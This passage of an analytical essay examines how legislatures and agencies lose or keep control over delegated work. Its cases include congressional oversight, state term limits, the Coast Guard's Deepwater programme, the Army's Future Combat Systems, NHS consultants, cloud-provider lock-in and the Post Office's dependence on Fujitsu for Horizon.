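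Neal Woods surveyed state administrators about requirements that agencies analyse a regulation's effects before adopting it. Administrators who faced such requirements reported that elected politicians had less influence over the content of regulations, especially where the requirement was a cost-benefit test. This may be because a cost-benefit analysis is another document that experts write and politicians can't easily check. Alternatively, legislatures may impose these tests where they already have little influence.

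### What quiet oversight means

A low number of congressional hearings, like a high approval rate, can mean either that officials are complying or that nobody is checking. Weingast and Moran favoured the first explanation for the FTC. They argued that the threat of sanctions from Congress, the "club behind the door", kept officials in line, much like Weber's whip.

Moe (1987), in *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"*, accepted that legislators influence agencies but objected that his opponents had left out many other influences. Presidents appoint commissioners, courts review decisions, and an agency's leaders and staff have their own views and know things that legislators don't. A correlation between a subcommittee's ratings and an agency's caseload can't show that the subcommittee was responsible unless the study accounts for these influences.

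The FTC's history makes this a serious objection. In 1969 the American Bar Association and a team working with the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader each published a scathing report on the commission. President Nixon then appointed chairmen who reorganised it, including Miles Kirkpatrick, who had led the Bar Association's inquiry. The commission might well have moved toward consumer cases under these chairmen even if the subcommittee had been less liberal.

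*Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) found that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. This weakens the claim that Congress simply neglects oversight, but it doesn't show that Congress controls agencies. *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014) warns that Congress may be most visibly active where it has already failed to direct an agency. *Congress in the Administrative State* argues that hearings do change how agencies behave, because they carry an implicit threat of legislation. If that is the reason, hearings should matter less when Congress is too divided to legislate.

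It is more informative to find legislatures that have become weaker or more divided and see who gains.

### When legislators know less

Term limits are close to an experiment. In the early 1990s, 21 American states limited how long state legislators could serve, and 15 still had those limits in 2011. Voters imposed most of them to get rid of career politicians, not to help officials. In 1998, 60% of the members of Michigan's lower house were new.

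Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006), in *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, compared states with and without term limits. They sent the *2002 State Legislative Survey* to all 7,430 state legislators, and 40% replied. Term limits had virtually no effect on what kind of people won office, but they increased the power of governors and the bureaucracy over legislation and weakened party leaders and committee chairs. The evidence consists of legislators' own opinions, and states that adopted limits may already have differed from the others.

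The evidence of a change in budgeting is more convincing because budget changes are recorded. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report chronicles downside of term limits* (2006) describes four detailed case studies, which found that legislators made far fewer changes to governors' budgets after term limits took effect. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reviewed the wider research and concluded that legislators also oversaw agencies less, largely because they were inexperienced. Yet it found no clear evidence that the laws became better, worse or different in kind. Governors and officials may have wanted much the same laws as the veteran legislators. Legislatures also adapted by training new members and hiring more experienced staff.

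Inexperienced legislators would presumably ask officials for help more often. Hardwick (2024) tested this in *Limiting More Than Terms?* with a 2016 survey of state agency heads. Of the 793 people invited, 110 gave complete answers. They rated how often various exchanges took place, from 0 (never) to 3 (at least weekly).

| Average frequency | No term limits | Term limits |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators ask the agency head for information | 1.60 | 1.16 |
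| The agency head asks legislators for information | 1.31 | 0.78 |
| Any direct contact | 2.06 | 1.73 |

The difference in general contact was no longer statistically significant once Hardwick controlled for agency type, agency size and other factors, but both differences in information-seeking remained. Term-limited legislators apparently consulted officials less, contrary to Hardwick's prediction. The sample is small, and the survey can't show whether the information changed anyone's mind. Still, the result looks more like neglect than dependence on experts. Officials may gain authority because legislators aren't asking about a subject at all.

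Legislators who expect to leave soon can try to bind officials first. Hardwick cites a 2019 study by Mona Vakilifathi, who found that term-limited legislatures passed laws leaving agencies less discretion. But writing a detailed law takes time and staff. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan measured the length of state laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and of labour laws in parliamentary democracies. They reasoned that a longer law usually leaves officials less choice. Length is a crude measure, though, because a long law can also give an agency many new powers. State legislatures wrote longer laws when they were in conflict with the governor, especially if they had the capacity to do so, which Huber and Shipan judged by how well legislators were paid. A legislature without that capacity may distrust its officials just as much and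 still have to leave the details to them.

Poorly paid legislators also rely more on agencies for ideas. Boushey and McGrath (2016), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Bureaucratic Influence in the American States*, found that officials play a larger part in policymaking where legislators have less expertise, because amateur politicians leave agencies to define problems and work out solutions. But officials' influence may not fall steadily as more legislators make politics a career. *Legislative Careerism, Institutional Resources, and Administrative Influence Over Legislative Policy Making* reports that it follows a curve.

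### When legislators are divided

Congress has far more staff than any state legislature, but it divides oversight among many committees. By one count, 108 committees and subcommittees oversaw the Department of Homeland Security. In 1993 a joint committee of Congress telephoned agency officials to help work out which committees oversaw their agencies.

Clinton and colleagues asked federal executives in 2007 and 2008 how much influence Congress and the White House each had over their agency's policies. Of the 6,690 people they approached, 2,225 in 128 agencies and bureaus gave at least partial answers. The researchers subtracted each person's rating of congressional committees' influence from their rating of the White House's, for a score between −4 and +4. They also asked how many committees actively oversaw the agency, in bands such as "1–2" and "3–4".

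Across agencies, each step up to the next band was associated with a gain of 0.22 points for the White House. The difference between having no committees and having nine or more was roughly equivalent to Congress's influence falling from "a good bit" to "some" while the president's stayed the same. Among executives within the same agency, each step was associated with a gain of only about 0.07 points. These effects are modest and based on executives' impressions at a time when a Democratic Congress faced a Republican president.

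More committees could weaken Congress because the committees disagree or because so many are hard to coordinate. Clinton and colleagues compared thirty agencies and found that the number of committees still mattered after accounting for differences in political outlook between the committees, which had no clear effect. This suggests that the problem is coordination, though they describe this part of their evidence as weak.

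The study compares Congress with the White House, so it doesn't show whether agencies became more independent of both. A president or governor is also a principal with formal authority over the agencies, and the term-limit studies likewise found that governors gained power. Some of the authority that legislatures lose therefore goes to a rival principal instead of to the officials who do the work. This is easy to miss in research that follows only one principal.

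Officials probably have the most to gain when principals cannot agree. MacDonald (2009) explains that a congressional majority gives agencies less discretion when it disagrees with the president, because it doesn't want the president to use that discretion. The USC Bedrosian Center describes a study of more than 150,000 proposed and adopted state rules from 1994 to 2009, which found that agencies issued more rules when rival parties shared control of the government. This finding fits the clean-air example, in which officials could act because no majority could overturn their rules. But a deadlocked legislature may also pass fewer laws, which leaves agencies to deal with whatever comes up, and politicians on both sides may be content with that.

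### When discretion becomes drift

The amount of discretion a law grants is a poor guide to whether authority has drifted. The FTC had very wide powers in the 1970s, and its critics thought it had used them far beyond what Congress intended. But Congress could still enforce its own choice, and once enough members objected, they stopped the commission's most controversial work within about two years.

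The heating-grant office has much less discretion, but it could drift further. In the first winter, the office processes complete forms first just to get through the pile. A legislator could have this changed with a phone call, but few would hear about it, because the people who lose out don't know why they are waiting and have no organisation to find out for them. After ten years, the office has trained its staff and built its software around the habit. Most of the legislators who passed the law have left, and their successors assume that the law requires complete forms. If a few of them do object, the two chambers may disagree about whether to change the practice.

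Discretion becomes drift when legislators would not notice an agency choice they disliked, or could not agree to reverse it. There is fairly good evidence that both problems weaken legislatures. The evidence that career officials gain the lost authority is weaker, because it comes mostly from opinion surveys and because governors and presidents often gain more than career officials do.

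## What outsourcing does to the buyer's ability to judge

A government agency is the legislature's executor, but it becomes a principal when it hires a company to do some of its work. To stay in control, it needs the in-house competence to specify the work, judge the result and, if necessary, do the work itself.

Suppose a city hires a company to run its water pumps and keeps three engineers to supervise the contract. At first the engineers know the pumps better than the company does, because they used to repair them. A few years later, two have left and the third hasn't opened a pump since the contract began. The repair records are on the company's computers. If the company proposes to replace a pump for $400,000, nobody at city hall can tell whether a $50,000 repair would be enough. When the contract expires, the city may have to ask the company what the next contract should require.

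In Aghion and Tirole's terms, studying the options now takes the principal more effort, so she studies them less and approves more proposals. People who leave their work to AI tools may lose skills in a similar way. But a buyer can lose the ability to do the work and still judge it well. For example, a mayor who has never driven a refuse truck can easily check whether the bins are empty.

### Contractors that managed whole programmes

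In the early 2000s the US Coast Guard and the US Army each hired a contractor to manage a multibillion-dollar purchase. Such a contractor, known as a lead systems integrator, may write the requirements, choose and supervise the suppliers, and test what they deliver. In *Defense Acquisition*, a briefing for Congress, Grasso (2008) explains that agencies turned to integrators largely because they had decided they lacked the expertise to run such programmes themselves. The Pentagon said its purchasing workforce had shrunk by more than half between 1994 and 2005. Supporters also argued that private firms knew more about fast-changing commercial technology.

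The Coast Guard's Deepwater programme was a plan to replace or modernise more than 90 cutters (its larger vessels) and 200 aircraft, at an estimated cost of $17 billion over 30 years. The Coast Guard had never managed a purchase this large. In June 2002 it hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems (ICGS), a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The Coast Guard stated the results it wanted, such as intercepting illegal migrants at sea, and ICGS decided which ships and aircraft would achieve them. ICGS priced its proposal as a package, and Coast Guard officials later said they could not reject any single part. The offer was therefore much like the all-or-nothing budgets in Niskanen's model.

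The Coast Guard knowingly delegated the fleet's design to ICGS, but authority over some decisions moved further than it had intended. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the contract after about a year and a half. According to GAO's *Contract Management* (2004), an official explained that the Coast Guard had hired ICGS to choose suppliers because it lacked the expertise to do so itself. In practice, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman made those choices, rather than ICGS. Each company decided whether to make a component or buy it, and whether to hold a competition. Neither had to tell the Coast Guard before keeping a job for itself.

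By September 2003 the Coast Guard had placed $596 million of orders with ICGS, which passed more than 98% of the money to its two owners, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Lockheed Martin planned to keep 42% of its share for itself and its subsidiaries, and Northrop Grumman 51%. These figures don't prove that the companies overcharged. ICGS had based its prices for the first five years on competitions among suppliers, and the companies may have been the best firms for the work. But the Coast Guard couldn't find out, because it didn't measure how much competition took place.

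It also struggled to judge the contractor's performance. For the first year it rated ICGS 87%, or "very good", which earned the company $4.0 million of a possible $4.6 million bonus. The specialist who monitored the design and delivery of ships had sent in comments, but the evaluators left them out of the scores. He learned of this only when the auditors spoke to him. The programme manager's assessment had said overall management needed "substantial improvement".

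The Coast Guard had planned to compare the programme's lifetime cost with the cost of replacing its ships and aircraft in the traditional way. Instead, it used ICGS's own projection of about $71 billion, plus 10%, as the baseline. A contractor can easily look efficient against such a baseline by starting with a high estimate.

Few people were available to do better. The programme had 209 of the 264 staff it said it needed. Military officers moved on every three or four years, and the Coast Guard did not fund a post that would have let replacements train alongside them. More than 30 joint teams of Coast Guard and company staff were supposed to oversee the work, but at many meetings fewer than half the members turned up.

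The Coast Guard outsourced because it already lacked competence, and the contract then gave the experience of running a large programme to the contractor, ICGS. Officials were already telling auditors in 2004 that replacing ICGS was unrealistic, since the whole programme rested on its design.

### The Army's closer partnership

The Army's more ambitious programme, Future Combat Systems, involved developing fourteen major weapons and vehicles at once, along with a new information network to connect them. The Army planned to finish development in about five and a half years, less time than a single weapon usually takes. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) describes why the Army hired Boeing as its integrator in 2003. The infantry, armour, artillery and aviation branches had each developed their own equipment and coordinated badly. The Army also had too few people to run a separate office for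 each new system, and it was especially short of software and network specialists.

The Army and Boeing managed the work through joint teams. On the network team, Boeing's side had 28 representatives for every one from the Army. On the ground-vehicle team, where the Army had more expertise, the ratio was about 15 to 1. Some of those counted as Army representatives were contractors. One Army engineer can still refuse a proposal but can't check much of what 28 people produce.

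Boeing was more closely involved in the Army's decisions than a contractor would normally be. It helped to refine the requirements, jointly led the organisation that tested prototypes, and recommended how many prototypes to build. Members of the Army's test community worried that they could not work so closely with Boeing and still test its solution independently.

One change to the requirements shows how hard it is to say who was in control. The Army originally wanted vehicles of no more than 24 tons, so that a C-130 transport aircraft could carry them. After joint analysis with Boeing, it raised the limit to 29 tons, which meant using the larger C-17. The Army made the final decision and had a good reason for it, because the lighter armour it was developing itself had not worked as well as expected. But Boeing and its subcontractors had supplied the analysis of what was feasible. If they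 had been wrong, or had preferred a heavier vehicle for their own reasons, the Army might not have been able to tell.

The Army gained influence over the choice of suppliers. A main contractor on a weapons programme usually brings its own suppliers, but here the Army could veto Boeing's choices and took part in selecting companies several tiers down. GAO warned that if a supplier the Army had helped to choose performed badly, the Army would share the responsibility and might find it harder to act as a critical customer.

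The Office of the Secretary of Defense could have provided a more detached view. It approved the programme in 2003 although none of the critical technologies was mature, and it promised to review the programme again 18 months later but never did. When its own cost analysts estimated a cost 24–43% above the Army's figure, it didn't adopt their estimate. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations but insisted that the Army's relationship with Boeing was typical of a major weapons programme.

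The Army originally hoped that an integrator with no guaranteed role in production would concentrate on good development work. It later decided, openly, to use Boeing for early production too. According to Grasso, a GAO official told Congress in 2008 that the Army had thereby given up a key source of leverage, its freedom to choose who would build the equipment.

Yet the Army's superiors could still stop the programme, and they did not need to be able to design a better vehicle to do so. In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel its ground vehicles. He said their design did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan, and complained that the fee arrangements gave the government little leverage over costs. The Pentagon ended Future Combat Systems as a single programme a few months later.

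### How the Coast Guard took control back

Spotting a flaw in Deepwater's drawings would have taken expertise, but anyone could see the problems once the first boats arrived. ICGS had lengthened some of the Coast Guard's 110-foot patrol boats by 13 feet, in a project that cost about $95 million. In 2006 the Coast Guard took the converted boats out of service because of structural problems.

Other parts of government supplied some of the judgement that the Coast Guard lacked. The Congressional Research Service (2007) lists the Homeland Security Department's inspector general, GAO, the Defense Acquisition University and several members of Congress among the critics. In April 2007 the head of the Coast Guard acknowledged that the service had relied too heavily on contractors and announced that it would take over as integrator.

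GAO's *Coast Guard* (2009) describes how the Coast Guard divided up the work that ICGS had been doing.

| Decision | Under the ICGS contract | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Which ships and aircraft are needed | ICGS | The Coast Guard's capabilities directorate |
| Technical standards | ICGS | Its engineering, information technology and personnel directorates |
| Who builds new ships and aircraft | Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman | Its acquisition directorate |
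| What each should cost | ICGS | Its project managers, with a separate office checking their estimates |

The transfer was gradual. In 2008 the Coast Guard held an open competition for a new patrol boat and awarded the contract to Bollinger Shipyards. In March 2009 it agreed with ICGS that ICGS would get no new work after January 2011. The Coast Guard still needed Northrop Grumman to build its largest cutters, but planned to deal with the shipbuilder directly after the first three cutters.

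Once Coast Guard staff examined the requirements, they disagreed with some of the contractor's choices. In one small example, ICGS had specified that the new patrol aircraft be available for missions more of the time than the Coast Guard's own standards required, which a senior official said would have needlessly raised maintenance and operating costs. If nobody had been able to check the requirements, the Coast Guard would probably have gone on paying for extra availability it didn't want.

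The estimated price rose after the takeover. In 2007 the Homeland Security Department had approved a total of $24.2 billion, which turned out to be ICGS's expected contract costs. The Coast Guard's own estimates for seven of the ship and aircraft projects were about 39% higher, an increase of $2.7 billion. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2010) put the whole programme at roughly $28 billion as of July 2010.

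Some of the increase paid for things the old estimate had omitted, such as $124 million of spare parts for the patrol aircraft. Some paid for repairing weaknesses in the first three large cutters, and higher wages and material prices added several hundred million dollars. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the Coast Guard was a worse manager than ICGS, and nobody knows what the programme would have cost if ICGS had stayed in charge. But the Coast Guard could now see what it was paying for. It could work out, for example, that buying eight fewer patrol aircraft might keep that project within its original budget.

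Rebuilding the staff was slower. In April 2009 the acquisition directorate had filled 717 of its 855 posts. A year later about 20% of its posts were vacant, partly because Congress had authorised 100 new ones. Meanwhile about 170 employees of other contractors were helping the directorate, and some of them did work that the Coast Guard regarded as central to its own job. The Coast Guard also borrowed expertise from the Navy and from the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets standards for ship design.

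The audits also show that the Coast Guard regained authority over decisions much faster than it regained the competence to make them well. It ordered the new patrol boat before it had an approved document setting out what the boat had to do, because it considered the need urgent. It also expected to have six of its eight largest cutters built or under contract before it finished testing whether they suited its missions. A study of what mix of ships and aircraft it needed was not finished in summer 2009 as planned.

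Lockheed Martin kept some control for longer because the first version of Deepwater's communications system contained its proprietary software, so the Coast Guard depended on the company to maintain it. The Coast Guard bought some of the rights in 2009 but had not yet worked out how to support the system affordably. The Pentagon has had similar trouble maintaining its F-35 fighters.

Congress also changed the law to make it harder for agencies to repeat the experiment. A 2006 provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's online *Contracts*, bars a Pentagon integrator from having a direct financial interest in building any part of the system it manages, with exceptions for competitively chosen work. Under a 2008 act, from October 2010 the Pentagon could give new integrator contracts only to firms already doing that job on the same system. The act also required the defence secretary to build up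 a workforce large and skilled enough to make integrators unnecessary; the restriction alone could have left the work undone.

The Coast Guard's rules are stricter. A 2010 law, now in GovInfo's *Title 14—Coast Guard* in its current form, bars the Coast Guard from using a private company as a lead systems integrator. On large, long-lived purchases, contractors may not certify their own work, and the Coast Guard must keep control of technical requirements. Its own staff must chair the joint teams.

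DFARS's *209.570-2 Policy*, part of the Pentagon's purchasing rules, still contained these limits in May 2026. PolicyRisk's *Prohibition on Use of Lead Systems Integrators* records that Congress added a definition to the Coast Guard ban in 2025. The definition covers main contractors that aren't expected to do much of the building themselves, and firms hired mainly for purchasing work close to the government's own functions. Under it, a shipbuilder that designs and builds most of a vessel is still an ordinary contractor, even if the agency understands very little of the shipbuilder's work.

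### Consultants in English hospitals

Deepwater and Future Combat Systems were exceptional, and people studied them because they went wrong. Research on management consultants in the National Health Service also covers ordinary organisations. English hospitals belong to trusts, public bodies with their own managers and budgets, and many trusts regularly pay consultants for advice on strategy, finance or reorganisation.

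*The Impact of Management Consultants on Public Service Efficiency* (2019), by Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and colleagues, followed 120 trusts from 2009/10 to 2012/13. Trusts that spent more on consultants tended to become less efficient, although some improved. *The Management Consultancy Effect* (2022), by the same researchers, used four years of data on hospital trusts to study demand for consultants. It found that trusts that had used consultants more in the past went on to use them more later, a pattern it called "demand inflation", and that this was associated with inefficiency.

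Consultants could create demand for themselves in several ways. They may identify new problems while solving the first one, or get to know the managers who award the next contract. Demand could also come from a loss of in-house competence. If a trust hires consultants to redesign its operating schedules, its own managers don't learn how to do it and will need help again the next time the schedules have to change.

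But the same correlation could arise even if consultants had no influence on demand. One trust might have an old building, a large debt and a shortage of doctors, while another has none of these problems. If the first hires consultants every year and the second never does, past use predicts later use perfectly, even though the consultants did not create the demand. The first trust will also look inefficient because of problems it had before the consultants came.

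Following the same trusts over several years lets researchers compare each trust with itself and so rule out differences that never change, but not a problem that starts in the second year and lasts until the fourth. Four years may also be too short to capture the benefits of a reorganisation that is expensive at first. Spending on consultants is only an indirect sign of competence, since it doesn't measure what the trust's managers could have done themselves.

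A better test would look at trusts that had to change their use of consultants for an outside reason. In 2015, for instance, regulators began requiring many English trusts to get approval for consultancy contracts worth more than £50,000. If past use creates dependence by weakening managers' skills, trusts that had relied heavily on consultants should have struggled more under the new rule than equally troubled trusts that had not. Until someone makes such a comparison, the hospital studies are better evidence of a lasting habit than of lost competence.

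### Why refuse collection is easier to outsource

American cities have hired private companies for decades to collect refuse, tow cars and maintain streets, usually without problems like Deepwater's. In *Contracting for Government Services*, Jonathan Levin and Steven Tadelis (2010) combined national surveys of cities with city managers' ratings of how hard it would be to write and supervise a contract for each service. Cities were less likely to use private contractors when performance was hard to specify and measure.

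*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), which studies prisons, offers part of the explanation. In its model, whoever runs a service can look for ways to cut its cost and ways to improve it. A contract can't list everything that matters, and cost cuts may harm some aspect of quality that it leaves out. Suppose a private prison company could save $300,000 a year by hiring less experienced guards, which would make the prison more dangerous. If the state would pay $500,000 to avoid this, the harm outweighs the savings. The company will hire them anyway if the contract doesn't mention the guards' experience, because it keeps the savings and other people bear the harm.

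More formally, let effort *e* on cutting costs save *c*(*e*) and reduce quality by an amount worth *b*(*e*). If each unit of effort costs 1, the total benefit to both sides is greatest when *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1. The contractor ignores *b* and continues until *c*′(*e*) = 1, so it cuts costs too far. Effort *i* on improvements adds quality worth *β*(*i*), but the contractor must persuade the government to pay extra for an improvement. If they split the gain equally, the contractor stops when *β*′(*i*)/2 = 1, so it makes too few improvements.

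A public employee needs the government's approval to cut costs or improve quality. The government can also replace her and keep some of the benefit of her ideas, so she has even less reason to look for improvements than a contractor does. She also looks for fewer savings, but the government can refuse those that would do more harm than good. Private contracting is therefore better when cutting costs does little damage to quality, or when new ideas matter a lot. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny thought the case for contracting was strong in refuse collection and weaker in prisons.

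They also thought the case was strong in weapons production. That may seem odd after Deepwater, but the Coast Guard had long bought ships from private shipbuilders without handing over so much control. In Deepwater, it also let the contractor decide what kinds of ships the Coast Guard needed and supply the benchmark for judging their cost.

The model leaves out the loss of in-house competence. It assumes that both sides can see the quality of the service, even if they couldn't prove it in court, and that what the contract can cover stays the same. Under these assumptions, the contractor's freedom over whatever the contract omits is part of the original bargain, not drift. In practice, what a contract can cover depends partly on what the buyer's staff know. An experienced prison governor would know to ask for a minimum number of experienced guards on each shift. If she retires and nobody replaces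 her, the next contract may omit the requirement, and the contractor would then gain control over staffing without anyone deciding to give it away.

Refuse collection is less vulnerable because residents do much of the checking. They know the same day if a truck misses their street, and they usually complain. The city doesn't need to understand how the company plans its routes, and it can compare the price with what neighbouring cities pay.

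Levin and Tadelis's data cover how cities chose providers, not what happened afterwards, so their findings don't prove that cities keep control of everything they contract out. Cities may also avoid trouble partly by keeping the riskiest services in-house. Better evidence comes from cities that reversed their contracting decisions. In *Privatization and Its Reverse*, Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner (2004) linked surveys from 1992 and 1997 to track changes in the same local governments' arrangements. Many had contracted out new services, but many had also taken services back. Problems with monitoring and contractors' incentives helped explain both changes. Hefetz and Warner later found that between 1997 and 2002 cities took back more services than they newly contracted out.

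In surveys, city officials who had taken a service back most often cited poor quality as the reason, followed by disappointing savings. These officials could therefore still judge the service after outsourcing it and act on that judgement. The surveys can't show how many other cities were getting poor service without realising it, or knew but could not take the work back.

A city can also contract out only part of a service. In the late 1970s Phoenix, Arizona, began inviting private companies to bid for refuse collection one district at a time, and let its own public works department compete. David Osborne and Ted Gaebler recount in *Reinventing Government* (1992) that the department lost the early contests, improved its methods and won back every district by the late 1980s. Because the city still had crews at work in other districts, it knew what the job should cost. It also had trucks and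 drivers, while a city that had outsourced everything would have needed to buy trucks and hire drivers before it could take the service back.

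## When replacing the supplier costs too much

A switching cost is anything the principal must spend or lose to replace an executor. For example, a city needs trucks and drivers before it can take back refuse collection. Retraining, exit fees and the months when the new arrangement works badly also count. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep the principal with an executor it would otherwise leave.

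A locked-in customer may have several good alternatives and would choose one of them if it were starting afresh, but it stays because switching costs too much. Lock-in differs from monopoly, where there is no other supplier to hire, and from satisfaction, where the customer would stay even if switching were free.

### How competition turns into dependence

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), the economist Oliver Williamson described a "fundamental transformation" that can follow the signing of a contract. Ten firms may compete for a job on equal terms. The winner then learns the customer's business and builds equipment for it, while the customer adapts its procedures to the winner's. When the contract comes up for renewal, the other nine firms lack this experience and equipment and can't easily match the winner. The winner depends on the customer too, because equipment built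 for one buyer may be worth little to anyone else.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that when something comes up that a contract doesn't cover, whoever owns the asset involved decides. In insurance, for example, the client list is a valuable asset. If the insurance company owns the list, it keeps the clients when it parts with a broker, so the broker has to put up with changes he dislikes. If the broker owns it, he can take the clients to another insurer, so the company has to treat him more carefully. Much the same applies to software and to the technical data needed to repair a weapon.

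A buyer shouldn't necessarily own everything, though. Grossman and Hart argued that a supplier has less reason to improve an asset it doesn't own, much like the public employee in Hart's later model of prisons.

### How much a locked-in principal will tolerate

A principal will tolerate any departure from her wishes that costs her less than leaving would.

Suppose a rival offers an equally good service at the same price, but moving to it would cost the principal £15 million. If she needs the service for five more years, then, ignoring interest, she gains by leaving only if staying would cost her more than £3 million a year extra. The incumbent can therefore charge her up to £3 million a year more than the rival would, make choices that harm her by up to that amount, or combine the two. For instance, it might add £1 million to the annual bill and impose a reporting system that creates £2 million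 a year of extra work for her staff.

If *S* is the switching cost, *T* the number of years, *p* the extra price per year and *h* the yearly harm from unwanted choices, she stays as long as:

(*p* + *h*) × *T* ≤ *S*

This is an upper limit, because the incumbent would also lose something if she left, so she may be able to bargain for better terms. She can lower the limit in advance by keeping a second supplier, which makes leaving cheaper.

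The calculation assumes that the terms stay the same for five years. If the incumbent instead changes them every year, and the principal always expects the latest terms to last, she will accept a loss of £3 million in the first year, then £3.75 million (£15 million divided by the four remaining years), £5 million, £7.5 million and finally £15 million. In total, she loses £34.25 million to avoid a move that would have cost £15 million, although staying looked no worse than leaving in each year.

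### Early discounts and long contracts

Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer (2007) reviewed the economics of switching costs in *Coordination and Lock-In*. Suppliers often compete hard for new customers and then charge them more once they are locked in, a pattern they call "bargains-then-ripoffs". If several firms expect the winner to collect an extra £15 million later, competition may push them to offer discounts of up to £15 million at the start. The customer then pays roughly the same overall as without lock-in.

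A discount may not make up for supplier choices that the customer doesn't want. Suppose the reporting system costs the customer £2 million a year but saves the supplier only £0.5 million. Over five years the supplier gains £2.5 million, so it won't offer a larger discount than that to win the contract. The customer loses £10 million, which leaves it at least £7.5 million worse off after the discount. The officials who accept the discount may also move on and leave their successors to deal with the consequences.

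A long contract can prevent price rises by fixing the price in advance. But suppose it includes a £5 million penalty for leaving early, which brings the total cost of leaving to £20 million, and the principal will tolerate up to £4 million of harm a year. The incumbent can't raise its price, so it can impose all £4 million through choices that the contract doesn't cover. The principal may therefore have less control over the work, even though the contract protects her budget.

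Suppliers also have reasons not to exploit their existing customers. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a firm that charges old and new customers the same price can't raise it for the old ones without putting off the new ones. This matters most in a growing market, where many customers have yet to choose a supplier.

### Cloud computing

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software over a network. In July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, concluded that competition between them was not working well. According to its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), UK customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, and fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. Microsoft and Amazon each had 30–40% of the market for basic computing infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5–10%.

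Such a low switching rate is as hard to interpret as a 97% approval rate, because customers may be either locked in or content. Many told the CMA that they valued their providers' quality and innovation, but the CMA identified obstacles to leaving. Providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out of their clouds, and these fees fall most heavily on smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. Each cloud also has its own features and interfaces, and staff who know one may not know another. Many customers thought the costs of switching or of using several clouds outweighed the benefits.

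The CMA calculated that if cloud prices were 5% above those in a well-functioning market, UK customers would pay about £500 million a year too much. The 5% was illustrative, not an estimate of actual overcharging, and some cloud prices had fallen in recent years. Stronger evidence of overcharging is that Microsoft and Amazon had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. Switching costs only partly explain these high returns, since new rivals also need enormous sums to build data centres. The CMA did not object to agreements that commit customers to a certain level of spending, because other providers could profitably compete against those agreements.

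The European Union has tried to reduce switching costs through its Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. According to PYMNTS, providers can require at most two months' notice and must typically complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, most providers may not charge for switching, but they may still impose proportionate penalties for ending a contract early. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* that it remains unclear whether customers can end a fixed-term contract early at all.

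Some of these rights may also shrink, because the European Commission has proposed exemptions for smaller providers and custom-made services. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, says the exemption for custom-made services would cover contracts signed before 12 September 2025, but it would not apply to basic infrastructure, and providers would still have to remove switching charges. The proposal was still under negotiation in June 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

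Providers began to cut fees before the ban took effect. TechRound reports that Google stopped charging for transfers when customers run work on two clouds in parallel, although the Act would have let it pass on its costs. *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* records that Google told the CMA it had considered the Act's timetable when it gave departing customers 60 days to move their data for free. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft also agreed to remove egress fees, for at least 180 days, for UK customers who switch.

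It is less clear whether customers have gained much choice. In March 2026 the CMA wrote that the effect of Amazon's and Microsoft's changes remained to be seen, and planned to review progress six months later. Fees are also only part of the switching cost. If they made up £1 million of the £15 million in the earlier example, abolishing them would only reduce what the incumbent could impose from £3 million to £2.8 million a year. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce some of the engineering work of switching, although customers may also face costs when switching between AI models.

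### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon is the computer system that runs the tills and accounts in British post offices. The government-owned Post Office agreed the contract with Fujitsu and its subsidiary ICL in July 1999. According to the BBC's *Post Office paid £600m to continue using Horizon*, the original £548 million deal did not give the Post Office ownership of the core code. The Treasury had warned the prime minister, Tony Blair, that ICL would not grant permanent licences for all the intellectual property, so whoever owned it could "drive a costly settlement with the Post Office".

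The Post Office has wanted to change supplier since 2012. It considered buying the code or building a new system, but thought both too expensive. Three attempts to reduce its dependence on Fujitsu failed.

- **IBM.** The Post Office hired IBM to build a replacement, but the project collapsed in 2016 at a cost of £40 million. It then extended Fujitsu's contract for at least four years, for £107 million. Ian Makgill, a procurement specialist, told the BBC that without any rights to Horizon's software IBM would have had to start from scratch.
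- **The cloud.** In 2021, as the Post Office's *IT services* (2021) sets out, it planned to move Horizon out of Fujitsu's data centres by March 2023. It could not resolve the technical problems, Computer Weekly reports, and according to The Stack it decided to "pivot back" to Fujitsu's data centres.
- **An in-house system.** The Post Office also started to write its own replacement, New Branch IT. Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued* reports that the budget grew from £180 million to £1.1 billion. The Independent reports that the Post Office later dropped the project amid concerns about its cost.

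The in-house project also shows how a loss of competence can raise switching costs. Outside reviewers found too few senior leaders with experience of a project this size. The Post Office wanted to increase the team from 327 people to 526 by March 2025, but the reviewers thought it couldn't, partly because the salaries it offered weren't competitive.

Meanwhile, each extension looked cheap compared with leaving. The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), a March notice, covers a year of service and upgrades worth up to £63 million. In November, in a second notice with the same title, the Post Office announced another year, to March 2027, for £41 million. It said this was less than 5% of the contract's original value of about £847 million. But the total had by then reached £2.479 billion, almost three times the original. Most of this presumably paid for services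 the Post Office needed, so the increase doesn't measure the cost of lock-in.

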